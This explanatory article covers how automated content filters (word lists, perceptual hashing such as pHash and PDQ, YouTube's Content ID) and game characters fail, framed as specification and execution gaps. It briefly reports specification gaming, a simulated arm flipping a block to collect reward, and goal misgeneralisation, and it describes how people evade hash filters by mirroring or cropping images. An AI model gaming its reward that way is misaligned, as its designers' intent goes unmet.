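# Failure modes of automated content filters and of in-game AI characters

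## What content filters and game characters are, and how they depart from what was intended

A content filter is software that decides whether text, images, audio or video break a set of rules. Social networks, email services, marketplaces and online games use them to control which posts, files and messages people may publish or see. A non-player character (NPC) is a game character controlled by software rather than by a player, such as a shopkeeper, an enemy soldier or the opposing team's goalkeeper. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games, where a referee plays every character that the players do not.

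Content filters and game characters both fail in ways that people notice at once. A filter may delete a harmless photograph or leave a threat online. A game character may run into a door frame or attack a customer who was about to pay. To explain such a failure, one needs some idea of what the system does when it works.

### One post on its way through a filter

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a new bread knife to a cookery forum whose rules forbid weapons. The filter receives the image file and perhaps the caption, and may also use account details such as the user's age or earlier activity. *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), divides what can happen next into stages.

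Software first compares the photograph with a database of known prohibited files and finds no match, because the picture is new. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign items to categories, then scores how likely the image is to show a weapon. In this example, the score is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A filter needs a rule for turning that score into an action. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), published by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A common rule is a threshold, the score at which the filter acts. The cookery forum might automatically delete everything above 0.95 and send everything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a person, who would then review the bread knife post.

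A human reviewer now looks at the photograph and applies the forum's rules. If the reviewer also sees a weapon, the forum removes the picture and may penalise the user. The penalties the ICO lists include blocks on posting or commenting and temporary or permanent bans. Some services record a strike for each violation and ban the account after a set number. The user can then appeal, and a person typically examines both the photograph and the earlier decision.

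Many services skip parts of this sequence. The ICO notes that a service may act without human review, wait for users to report posts, and check material before or after publication. How appeals work in practice is disputed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement" but leaves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that the company's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Both descriptions could be accurate if many appeals never reach a final human decision, but neither source establishes how many do.

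Platforms automate filtering largely because of the volume of material. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026. That was about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads in three months. Automated systems detected and took down 178,014,154 of the removed videos, or 97%. TikTok later reinstated 8,838,710, a count that leaves out any wrong removal nobody caught.

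A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless material that the filter treats as prohibited, such as a dentist's appointment reminder that an email service puts in the junk folder. A false negative is prohibited material that the filter lets through, such as a fake parcel notice that reaches the inbox and asks for card details.

Reducing the number of violations a filter misses often increases the number of harmless posts it removes, and vice versa. Meta's 2022 account illustrates this with three images. The first shows a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost the same, but two small wording changes make the headline true. A filter that removes anything resembling the original will delete the true headline, while one that removes only near-exact copies will miss the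 screenshot. Similarity alone cannot resolve this trade-off, because the harmless image resembles the original at least as closely as the harmful copy does. Precision, recall and the base rate of violations quantify the trade-off.

### One decision by a game character

An NPC's actions depend on the game state, which is the program's record of what is true in the game world, such as positions, possessions and completed tasks. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) gives the example of a character that patrols an area and follows the player once it discovers them. At each decision, the character's software reads the relevant part of the game state, including the player's position and perhaps whether a wall blocks the view, and chooses whether to keep patrolling or follow the player. The game then moves the character, plays the animation and records the new position, and the cycle repeats.

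How often the cycle runs depends on the game. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes how, in engines such as Unreal Engine 5, a controller periodically evaluates a tree of prepared behaviours against the current game state. A character that speaks can follow the same steps, with the software choosing a line of dialogue instead of a movement. For example, the software detects that the player has returned a lost ring and picks a line of thanks, which the game then displays.

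Trained models fit into this cycle too. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a goalkeeper built at Electronic Arts for the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. A hand-written system switches the keeper between states such as positioning and saving, and a small neural network replaces the part that positions the keeper. For each decision, the software has 200 millionths of a second to fetch observations from the game, run the network and return an action. On the slowest hardware they tested, this took 170 millionths of a second.

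A game character acts too quickly for a reviewer to step in, and it has no equivalent of the appeals process for content filters. Designers instead test the character before release and change it afterwards if players complain. Besides choosing a bad action, a character can fail in two other ways. Its software may lack a fact it needs, such as whether the building is on fire, because nobody programmed it to check. Or it may choose a sensible action that the game fails to carry out, for example because a fallen barrel blocks the only path.

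### Intended, written and actual behaviour

Content filters and game characters each have an intended behaviour (what the designers wanted), a written behaviour (what the rules, code or training target prescribe) and an actual behaviour (what the running system does). In a specification gap, the written rule does not match what the designers wanted, so the system may do the wrong thing even when it follows the rule perfectly. In an execution gap, the running system does not follow the written rule.

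This is a simplified form of a distinction from DeepMind. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the blog's first post, in which Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Their scheme contains three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is a perfect description of the designer's wishes, the design specification is the objective as stated, and the revealed specification is the objective one can infer from the system's behaviour. The simplified form describes only the behaviour, because a guard stuck in a doorway may not be pursuing any objective. It also drops the word "perfect", because designers' wishes are often vague and sometimes conflict.

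*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. This is an almost pure example of a specification gap, because the learning method worked correctly and the fault was in the reward.

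The same thing can happen with an image rule. Suppose the owners of a family marketplace want to keep out people who sell weapons or threaten others with them, so they write the rule "Remove any image that shows a weapon." The filter can follow this rule and still do what the owners don't want. It would remove a museum's photograph of a Bronze Age sword advertising an exhibition, and it would allow a dealer's typed price list for pistols because the image shows no pistol.

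In an execution gap, the rule is sound but the filter fails to apply it. Suppose the owners rewrite the rule to cover sales and threats and exempt museums. The classifier still gives a high score to a photo of a woman holding a hair dryer at arm's length, and a low score to a photo of a rifle for sale against snow.

An error rate depends on whether decisions are graded against the written rule or against what the owners intended. A checker who uses the written rule will mark the removal of the sword as correct, although the owners would call it a false positive. Such an audit measures only the execution gap, so a filter could score 100% on it and still remove museum content that the owners would want to allow.

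A shop guard in a game can fail in both ways too. The designers want the guard to stop thieves and leave customers alone, so they give it the rule "Chase any character who is holding an item they have not paid for." A player picks up a loaf to carry it to the counter, and the guard attacks. Another player throws a candlestick out of the window, walks out empty-handed and collects it from the street. Both outcomes follow from the rule as written. Even if the designers change the rule to cover anyone who takes unpaid goods out of the shop by any route, the guard may fail to apply it. The game might register a payment half a second late, so that the guard seizes a customer who has paid. Or the map of walkable ground might have a hole at the threshold, so that the guard runs on the spot while the thief leaves.

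Training can create an execution gap even without a bug. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe one form of this in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They call it goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as its designers wanted. For example, a game character trained as a shop guard might earn its reward only for catching thieves, as its designers intended. If every thief in the practice levels ran, the guard could learn to catch anyone who runs. In the finished game, it would then skilfully tackle innocent customers who were running.

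The boundary between the gaps is less firm than these examples make it look. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition the guard who tackles runners has a faulty specification. Programming mistakes are also hard to classify. A computer runs code exactly as written, so if the code is the written rule, every typing error misstates the intention. The most useful comparison is usually with the last version of the rule that the designers would defend if someone read it to them. By that test, the late payment is a failure of execution. Where a rule exists only as code, as it may for a minor game character, an outsider may be unable to tell a typing error from a bad idea.

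Although the distinction is not always clear, it helps in choosing a fix. More training examples may teach the marketplace's classifier to recognise hair dryers, but they won't help the museum under the original rule, since a more accurate classifier would find more of its swords. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed, so specifying a trained agent's task correctly matters more as algorithms improve. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) conclude that, for software in general, even a mathematical proof that a program meets its stated requirements cannot show that the requirements capture what people wanted.

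### When nobody had decided

Some failures fit neither gap neatly because the designers never decided what they wanted. The marketplace's owners may have no view on whether a water pistol or a dagger tattoo counts as a weapon until they see a picture of one, and then they may disagree with each other. The guard's designers may never have considered what should happen when a player takes back a sword that the shopkeeper stole.

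Krentsel and colleagues give reasons to expect this. People can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule, and they revise their wishes as they watch a system work. In one example, someone only realises that refunds need human approval after a software agent has processed its first four-figure refund. The researchers trace mismatches between wishes and stated requirements to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change, and group them all under one "requirement gap".

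That works well for the refund, where the person reaches a clear verdict on seeing the case, but less well for the water pistol if the owners keep disagreeing, because they then have no shared intention that the rule could fail to express. Anyone who calls the filter's decision an error is then taking a side in the owners' argument. The practical remedy is for someone with authority to choose and write the choice down.

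### What the two kinds of system share, and where they differ

Filters and game characters can be studied together because both act unattended on input that their designers did not foresee. No one at the marketplace had seen the sword before the filter processed it, and the game studio had not planned for the candlestick. People also search both kinds of system for weak points. A dealer learns which pictures get through, and players of a football game learn where the goalkeeper is badly positioned and score the same goal repeatedly. The goalkeeper problem was serious enough that Sestini and colleagues developed a way to retrain their goalkeeper against a particular exploit in two to four hours.

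A content filter's errors can do more harm than a game character's. A false positive can deprive someone of an account, with its messages and contacts, and a false negative can expose someone to a threat or fraud from a sender they have never dealt with. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records that the chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images, including chessboards and spreadsheets, before reinstating them. A misbehaving game character mostly wastes its own players' time and spoils their enjoyment, and the studio can often compensate them within the game. Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016) reports that the makers of *Elite Dangerous* refunded the insurance costs of players who had lost ships to computer-controlled opponents with accidental super-weapons.

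Surprise also has value in a game. Players may enjoy a guard who unexpectedly bolts the door and waits. Forum users, however, need to predict what they may post, so a filter that reads "weapon" in an inventive new way doesn't help them. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal against the champion Lee Sedol. They add that they have no objective way to tell welcome novelty from unwelcome novelty.

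Game designers judge a character by the experience they are trying to create, and a more skilled character does not always improve that experience. Sestini and colleagues mainly wanted the new goalkeeper at Electronic Arts to move believably, and playtesters found that it did. Its save ratio was also 10% higher than the old goalkeeper's, which the researchers report as a side note.

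## Filters that search for listed words

The simplest kind of content filter searches text for words on a list of forbidden words. Online services have used word filters since at least the 1990s, mostly against swearing and slurs. Many online games run them on player chat and on the names players choose for their characters.

### How a word filter works

Suppose a game's list contains "ass", and a player types "What a CLASSIC!" in the chat. The filter first normalises the message, or puts it into a standard form, so that small differences in typing don't hide a listed word. It changes capitals to lower case, and it may also remove punctuation and spaces or replace symbols that resemble letters. It then searches the result for each string (sequence of characters) on its list and finds "ass" in "classic".

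Designers can have the filter block the message, mask the matching letters so that other players read "What a CL***IC!", or replace them with a milder word. Readers can often guess the word behind a mask, but a replacement can change the meaning without their noticing. OneNewsNow, a news site run by the American Family Association, used software that changed "gay" to "homosexual". *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) quotes a 2008 agency report on the sprinter Tyson Gay's fourth-place finish in a heat, in which the software had changed his surname to "Homosexual".

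Normalisation can also cause errors. If the filter removes spaces, "as suspected" becomes "assuspected", which contains the listed string "ass". Some filters also compare sounds. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name, because "wh" in Māori usually sounds like an English "f" and the filter matched the first syllable to a swear word. The Horniman Museum in London had email trouble in 2004, apparently because its own spam filter treated the name as "horny man", according to Smith.

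### Three ways to match

Substring matching finds a listed string anywhere, even inside a longer word. Whole-word matching finds it only when it stands alone as a word. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls substring matching much more dangerous than whole-word matching. A compromise is to search for a pattern but skip harmless words on an exception list.

All three rules catch "you ass". The table shows what they do with five harder phrases when "ass" is the only listed string and the exceptions are "class", "classic", "glass" and "pass".

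| Phrase | Substring | Whole word | Pattern with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a classic song" (harmless) | Blocks: false positive | Allows: correct | Allows: correct |
| "tickets to Nassau" (harmless) | Blocks: false positive | Allows: correct | Blocks: false positive |
| "you jackass" (insult) | Blocks: correct | Allows: false negative | Blocks: correct |
| "the ass in the nativity play" (harmless) | Blocks: false positive | Blocks: false positive | Blocks: false positive |
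| "nobody would miss you" (cruel) | Allows: false negative | Allows: false negative | Allows: false negative |

The designers can fix the Nassau error by adding the city to the exceptions, although they will probably do so only after somebody complains. The donkey error is harder to fix because the animal's name is spelled the same as the insult, so an exception for one also allows the other. No matching rule can catch the last phrase, because it contains nothing from the list.

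The choice between matching whole words and matching letters anywhere in the text also depends on the language. German joins words together, so the ordinary term for a state examination, *Staatsexamen*, contains "sex". Whole-word matching would not flag it, but would also miss insults inside compounds. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole-word matching needs extra software to find where each word begins.

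### Scunthorpe and later cases

The best-known failure of substring matching is the Scunthorpe problem, named after a steel town in Lincolnshire. In 1996, when the American internet company AOL had just entered the British market, Scunthorpe residents could not register because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell a vulgar word for the female genitals. The New Daily (2018) reports that AOL renamed the town "Sconthorpe" on its servers. Smith quotes an AOL spokeswoman, who told the local newspaper that the company had made the change "in order not to cause offense" and that technicians were working to remove the block.

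RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about the dangers of computer systems, printed letters about the case on 29 April of that year, so the story was not invented later, although ABC News' *Dr. Libshitz Can't Get an E-Mail Address* introduces it with "legend has it". One correspondent noted that AOL's new "o" turned the English vulgarity into a French one with the same meaning. Another wrote that the "am" in "America" means the same thing in Turkish, and suggested that perhaps AOL should censor its own name.

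AOL's filter seems to have followed its rule exactly, so the failure was a specification gap. The company wanted to keep out obscene text but wrote a rule that blocked certain sequences of letters, even inside longer words. Matching only whole words would have let "Scunthorpe" through, but it would not have prevented every later case.

**Surnames.** In May 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, dominated political news for almost a week, but his name did not appear in Twitter's trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes the Guardian's explanation that the site's anti-pornography filters had blocked it. Misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead. Whole-word matching would not have blocked the surname, but it would miss most obscene hashtags, because hashtags run words together. In 2008 the telecoms company Verizon refused to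 let a Dr. Libshitz use his surname in an email address, rejected his first request for an exception and later apologised.

**Technical terms.** The software for an online palaeontology conference in October 2020 blocked the words "bone", "pubic" and "stream". Palaeontologists use all three as whole words with their ordinary meanings, so the list was wrong for that audience and a more careful search would not have helped. In 2001, Yahoo's email filter replaced the programming command "eval" with "review" wherever it occurred, to stop messages from carrying harmful program code. This turned "medieval" into "medireview". Replacing "eval" only when it was a whole word would have avoided this, but might have left a gap for attackers.

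A word filter can block a harmless foreign word that is spelled like an offensive English one. In 2018 a customer of the American supermarket chain Publix ordered a graduation cake with the words "summa cum laude", Latin for "with highest honours". The website rejected the middle word, which is sexual slang in English. The customer explained the phrase in the special instructions, but the cake still arrived reading "Summa --- Laude".

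A fix at one company also doesn't prevent the same error at another. In April 2016, twenty years after AOL had the same problem, a band could post on Facebook about its show in Scunthorpe but could not pay to promote the post. Smith describes how Inversoft, which sold a rival filter, used the episode to advertise software that recognises a swear word embedded in a longer word.

### Names and chat in online games

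Games usually treat names more strictly than chat. Many let players turn off the chat filter for themselves. But a game checks a character's name before allowing it, because everyone can see the name for as long as the character exists.

On 27 October 2026 the game company Blizzard opened name reservations for *World of Warcraft: Forever*, a version of its online role-playing game. That evening it confirmed that the game was wrongly refusing names. Output Lag's *WoW* (2026) reports that the cause was a list of restricted names, which blocked any name containing "con". Players found that the game refused "Connie". It also refused "frogmage", which contains "gm", a common abbreviation for the game masters who supervise play.

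This list is separate from Blizzard's profanity filter. It holds the names of major Warcraft characters and names that the company blocks for technical reasons. Blizzard did not explain why "con" was on it. The reason may be that Windows reserves "con" as a device name and does not allow ordinary files to use it.

The symptom was the same as at AOL, but this was an execution gap, because Blizzard called it a bug and the software was evidently matching fragments when it should have matched names. A smaller example comes from Discourse, a program for running forums. In *Unexpected censoring in topic title*, forum owner cm0nt0y4 reported that the software refused any title containing the letter "k", which was not on the list of censored words. The developers confirmed that a recent change had caused the fault and fixed it.

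Blizzard promised to correct the problem at the next server restart, after which players could try again. But *Claim Your World of Warcraft* had offered names on a first-come, first-served basis to people who had bought certain editions in advance, so someone who had asked for "Connie" in the first minute lost the advantage of asking early.

During testing, the filter had already made the opposite error of allowing offensive names. The new game gives each character a first name and a surname, and TweakTown's *Blizzard cracks down on inappropriate WoW Forever names with beta suspensions* (2026) describes players combining them into crude phrases. If a filter checks each half against the list separately, both can pass. Blizzard's *WoW Forever Beta* (2026) announced that staff were forcing players to rename characters and had removed some people from the test. In October, on the same day that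 the filter blocked "Connie", several players said that names containing real slurs were still getting through.

People sometimes change a name to avoid automatic filters. Chaosium, a publisher of tabletop games, announced in October 2026 that its next board game would rename Shub-Niggurath, a god invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, as Shub-Gorath. Girdwood (2026), in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*, quotes the company as saying that the old name sometimes triggers filters, which could hinder players who discuss the game online. Chaosium also said that some people found the name hurtful, particularly given Lovecraft's own views, although scholars agree that it does not derive from the slur it resembles. Whether blocking the name is a mistake therefore depends on whether the filter's owners wanted to spare those people or only to stop the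 use of the slur.

The Canadian magazine *The Beaver* became *Canada's History* in 2010, partly because filters blocked its emails. Renaming like this hides false positives, because the filter no longer has the old name to block, and no count of wrongly blocked messages includes the loss of that name.

### What a list misses

A word list contains only the terms somebody has thought to add, and people keep inventing new ones. Smith gives the example of the aubergine emoji, which by 2016 had replaced an older sexual symbol made of typed characters. The filter lets a new term through until the list's owners learn of it and add it. Adding the emoji may also block messages about food.

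Altered spellings cause a similar delay. Even "#cummnings", probably a typing error by Twitter users, got past the filter. People who want to avoid a filter can test it as often as they like, since they can see at once whether they have succeeded. They also share what they learn. The broadcaster Tom Scott observed that when one child in a classroom knows how to get round a filter, all of that child's friends soon do.

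Threats and insults made of ordinary words are harder to filter. "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains no word that a game could sensibly forbid, and whether it is a threat depends on who sends it and why. Adding the whole sentence to the list would catch only that sentence. Alison Gianotto, who wrote a free word filter called BanBuilder, warned its users that a determined person will find a way to post something awful whatever filter is in place.

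### Whether longer lists help

When a filter misses an insult, the natural response is to add it to the list. If the filter matches substrings or whole words and has no exceptions, the longer list still blocks everything the shorter one did. New entries can therefore reduce false negatives but not false positives.

The harm an entry does depends largely on its length. In a million harmless messages of 30 random letters each, a filter using substring matching would find a given three-letter string by accident about 1,600 times. The string can start at 28 places in each message, and the chance of a match at each place is 1 in 17,576 (26 × 26 × 26). A four-letter string would match about 59 times, and a five-letter string about twice. Real language is not random, so actual strings vary widely from these figures. "Con", for example, matches by accident much more often than average because so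 many English words contain it.

The benefit of listing a word depends on how often people use it abusively. Designers tend to list the most common swear words first, so later additions usually catch fewer abusive messages. Suppose that, in a million messages, an obscure three-letter string appears 15 times as an insult and 1,600 times in harmless text. Adding it to the list would block more than 100 harmless messages for every abusive one.

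Longer lists do help with long, distinctive slurs that have no innocent use, especially when the filter matches only whole words. Exceptions can prevent some false matches. Whakatāne, for example, added its own name to the wireless filter's exception list. But an exception can also let through what the original entry was meant to block. In 2004, school computers in Britain blocked emails advertising the pantomime *Dick Whittington*. A general exception for "Dick" would have let those emails through, but also emails that used the word as an insult.

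Chinese mobile games use word-list filters on a large scale. In 2017, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined more than 180,000 different keywords that these games blocked. The authorities supply no central list, so each company has to guess what to include. The filters often block harmless phrases, and Chinese internet users have developed an extensive slang of puns and deliberate misspellings to get round them.

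### Why word filters survive

Word filters are fast and need no training examples or special hardware. Standard search methods look for every listed string in a single pass through the text, so even a long list adds little delay. A classifier that uses context may recognise that "ass" means a donkey in a description of a nativity play, but it takes more work to build and more computing power to run.

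A word filter also gives the same result for the same text every time, and its owners can usually trace a wrong refusal to one entry or one matching rule. Players of *World of Warcraft: Forever* worked out much of the pattern by comparing refused names. The game displayed only a notice that the name was restricted. Displaying the matched string would have made the pattern easier to find, but it would also have helped people who wanted to evade the filter.

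Another reason is that the people who choose a filter often don't suffer from its mistakes. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional setting that hides sexual material from search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society's website because "Sussex" ends in "sex". Smith quotes Google's Matt Cutts, who defended SafeSearch at the time by saying that people who opt in to it are mostly content with a cautious filter. That may well have been true of the searchers, but the society had not chosen the filter that hid its website.

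## Filters that match files against known material

A filter can't search a photograph for words, but it can check whether the file is a copy of one that someone has already examined and put on a list. Services use such filters mainly to detect child sexual abuse images, terrorist videos and unlicensed music and film. A list of files should produce fewer false matches than a list of words, because each entry identifies one particular file, while a word may have several meanings. How many fewer depends on how loosely the filter defines a copy.

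### Exact and perceptual hashes

The filter's list usually holds a hash of each known file, a short code that software computes from the file. A company can therefore search for abuse images without storing any.

An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is a code that software computes from every bit of a file. Identical files always get the same code, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Two different files practically never share a code by accident. But a picture saved in another format looks the same and gets a new code, so the filter misses it. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, describe how people recirculated footage of the March 2019 Christchurch terrorist attack with minor changes to avoid exact matching.

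A perceptual hash is a code computed from the picture as a viewer sees it, so that similar pictures get similar codes. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training picture generators, gives the recipe for a popular one called pHash. With the comparison added, the whole process has four steps:

1. The software turns the picture into shades of grey and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, which discards colour and fine detail.
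2. It describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and measures the strength of each. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns.
3. It finds the median of the 64 strengths, then writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The result is a 64-bit code.
4. It compares this code with every code on the list and counts the places where the two differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places. If the count (the Hamming distance) is at or below the threshold, the filter acts.

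PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, works in much the same way but produces a 256-bit code. Its makers suggested counting two pictures as a match if their codes differ by 30 bits or fewer. Dalins, of the Australian Federal Police, and his co-authors tested this on 225,887 images from ten police investigations by altering each one and comparing the copy with the original. PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies saved in a new format but missed just over half of those with an opaque police logo in one corner. Cropping even a few per cent of the picture, or rotating it by more than about five degrees, usually made PDQ miss the copy.

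Mirroring a picture evades the filter even more effectively. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, found that PDQ codes for a photograph and its mirror image differed in about half their bits on average, the same as for two unrelated photographs. The software can compute extra codes for rotated and mirrored versions of a picture, but these were not enough to catch cropped pictures in the police test, where even the closest code was about 57 bits away on average. To catch such copies, the owners would have to raise the threshold to nearly 60, and the filter would then match more pictures unrelated to the list.

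### The arithmetic of collisions

A collision is a match between two unrelated files. To estimate how often collisions occur, suppose that unrelated pictures fall evenly across all the possible codes, as if a coin toss decided each bit. A 64-bit code has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, possible values. The number of codes that differ from a listed code in exactly *k* places is the binomial coefficient C(64, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* places out of 64. The chance that a random picture lands within 10 bits of that listed code is therefore

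[C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 10)] / 2⁶⁴.

The sum in the brackets is about 184 billion, which makes the chance that a harmless upload matches a given code about one in 100 million. But the filter compares each upload with every code on the list, so if the list has a million codes, about 1% of harmless uploads will match at least one.

| Bits that may differ | Chance of matching one given code | Wrong matches per 100 million harmless uploads, with a million listed codes |
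|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | about 4 |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | about 28,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 million |
| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | about 20 million |

A small change to the threshold can thus make a usable filter useless. Lengthening the list also increases collisions. A threshold that causes very few with a thousand codes will cause about a thousand times as many with a million.

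In theory, longer codes make chance collisions much less likely. For PDQ's 256 bits and threshold of 30, the same formula gives a chance of about one in 10³⁸ for each listed code, so a collision by pure chance would never happen on any service.

### Why real pictures collide more often

Real pictures are spread unevenly across the possible codes. McKeown and Buchanan measured this for some popular hashes by comparing each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. If every bit of a 64-bit code were an independent coin toss, the distances between codes would centre on 32 bits with a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation was about 4.2 for pHash but nearly 8 for Wavehash, another 64-bit method, which is about what a code with only 16 independent bits would give. Wavehash gave 5,527 of the photographs exactly the same code. PDQ came very near the coin-toss ideal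 for its length.

These results are for a general mixture of photographs, and a hash that does well on the mixture may still do badly on particular types of picture. *MONET* reports groups of unrelated images whose pHash codes differed by a single bit. One group showed horizontal stripes. Another showed small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. A third showed a shoe and a memory card, each in the middle of a white background.

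Different pictures of stripes can match because of how pHash works. A picture of horizontal stripes changes only from top to bottom, so (ignoring rounding errors) at most eight of the 64 wave patterns have any strength. The other 56 strengths are zero, and so is the median, so those 56 bits are 0 for every such picture. Two quite different sets of horizontal stripes can therefore differ in at most eight bits, and a filter with a threshold of 10 would match them all. The chessboards and spreadsheets over which Discord wrongly banned users in 2026 are also simple, repetitive images.

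The products on white backgrounds collide because pHash records little beyond the rough layout of a picture. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports tests on a large set of product photographs to find a threshold that would produce no more than one wrong match in 100 million comparisons. If the codes were spread evenly, 10 bits would be enough. But no pHash threshold was strict enough for these photographs, because different pictures too often had identical codes. In the same tests, pHash and similar hashes almost never matched two different photographs of one product, so a picture of a shoe can match one of a memory card but not one of the same shoe from another angle.

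Shared decoration also makes the hashes of unrelated pictures more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph, the average pHash distance between unrelated photographs fell from about 31 bits to 27. Screenshots from the same app share a frame, which may well have a similar effect.

PDQ includes a quality score, which lets a filter ignore pictures too uniform to give a useful code. A second check by another method can also help. The *MONET* team used pHash for a first pass and a trained neural network for a second. Neither precaution rules out deliberate collisions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people can make small, precise changes to a harmless picture so that it matches a listed one, or to a listed picture so that it no longer matches. It recommends human verification wherever a wrong match would have serious consequences.

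Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool for finding abuse images. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. The Commission does not specify whether this means comparisons or pictures. If it means comparisons, checking each upload against a list of a million codes could produce a false match for 1 in 50,000 uploads. If it means pictures, almost no service would ever have a false match. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their tests because Microsoft restricts access to it, and they called for evaluations that anyone can read.

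### Wrong and disputed entries

A longer code or a lower threshold reduces collisions. Even if the comparison is perfect, the filter can fail because the list includes a file that does not belong on it, a user has a right to post a copy of a listed file, or a prohibited file is too new to be on any list.

A wrong entry can do a lot of damage, because every service that uses the list will block every copy its filter finds. The best-known dispute over an entry involved a list of web addresses rather than hashes, but the mechanism is the same. On 5 December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British watchdog, listed Wikipedia's article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions. The original sleeve showed a naked child, and the IWF judged the picture "potentially illegal" under British law. Most large British internet providers used the list, so their customers could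 no longer read the article. The image file remained available because it had a different address.

The block also unintentionally disrupted editing on Wikipedia. The providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared servers, so Wikipedia could no longer tell a vandal from anyone else on the same network. It therefore stopped anonymous editing from six providers that served 95% of Britain's home users.

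The IWF removed the entry after four days, citing the context, the picture's age and its wide availability, but did not concede that the picture was legal. Whether the original entry was an error is therefore still open to argument, and better matching could not settle it. Reviewing the entries on the list helps. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their analysts do this for the hash databases they use.

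### Correct matches and lawful uses

Suppose a film teacher uploads a lecture that includes twenty seconds of a thriller. A filter can correctly identify the clip, but whether the teacher may show it depends on facts not in the file, such as whether she has a licence and whether her country's law allows quotation for teaching or criticism. If the owners intend to stop unlawful copying but the rule makes the filter act on every copy, they have a specification gap.

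YouTube's Content ID compares huge numbers of new uploads with reference recordings that rights holders supply. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the rights holder, who can choose in advance to block the video, track its viewing figures or collect its advertising revenue. Rights holders collect the revenue in over 90% of cases.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures from YouTube's transparency report. Content ID handled 2,502,941,368 claims that year, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour, with about 8.7 million claims withdrawn.

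Neither percentage is an error rate. Few disputes need not mean few errors, because some people put up with a wrong claim, and not every withdrawn claim was wrong. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the company counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond for 30 days. A record company may ignore a dispute over a video that earns a few pence, even if its claim is sound. Google's *Transparency Report* listed the same two reasons for the second half of 2023, when uploaders won over 65% of disputes.

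Uploaders who appealed after a claimant rejected their dispute did even better, with 75% winning. Only 10,698 claims in 2025 reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or let the video stay up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Manual claims are disputed more often than automatic ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts the dispute rates at 1.13% for manual claims and 0.54% for automatic ones, and suggests that human intervention provokes more complaints. The difference could also arise because people make manual claims mostly in cases that the matching could not settle, such as short or altered clips.

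YouTube's totals do not distinguish lawful quotations, collisions and false claims of ownership, but an outside test comes closer to doing so. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers described the technology itself as advanced and blamed the wrong flags on false entries by "copyright trolls", who claim works they do not own. They also found that Content ID does not allow for differences between countries, although the same piece of music may be free to use in one and protected in another.

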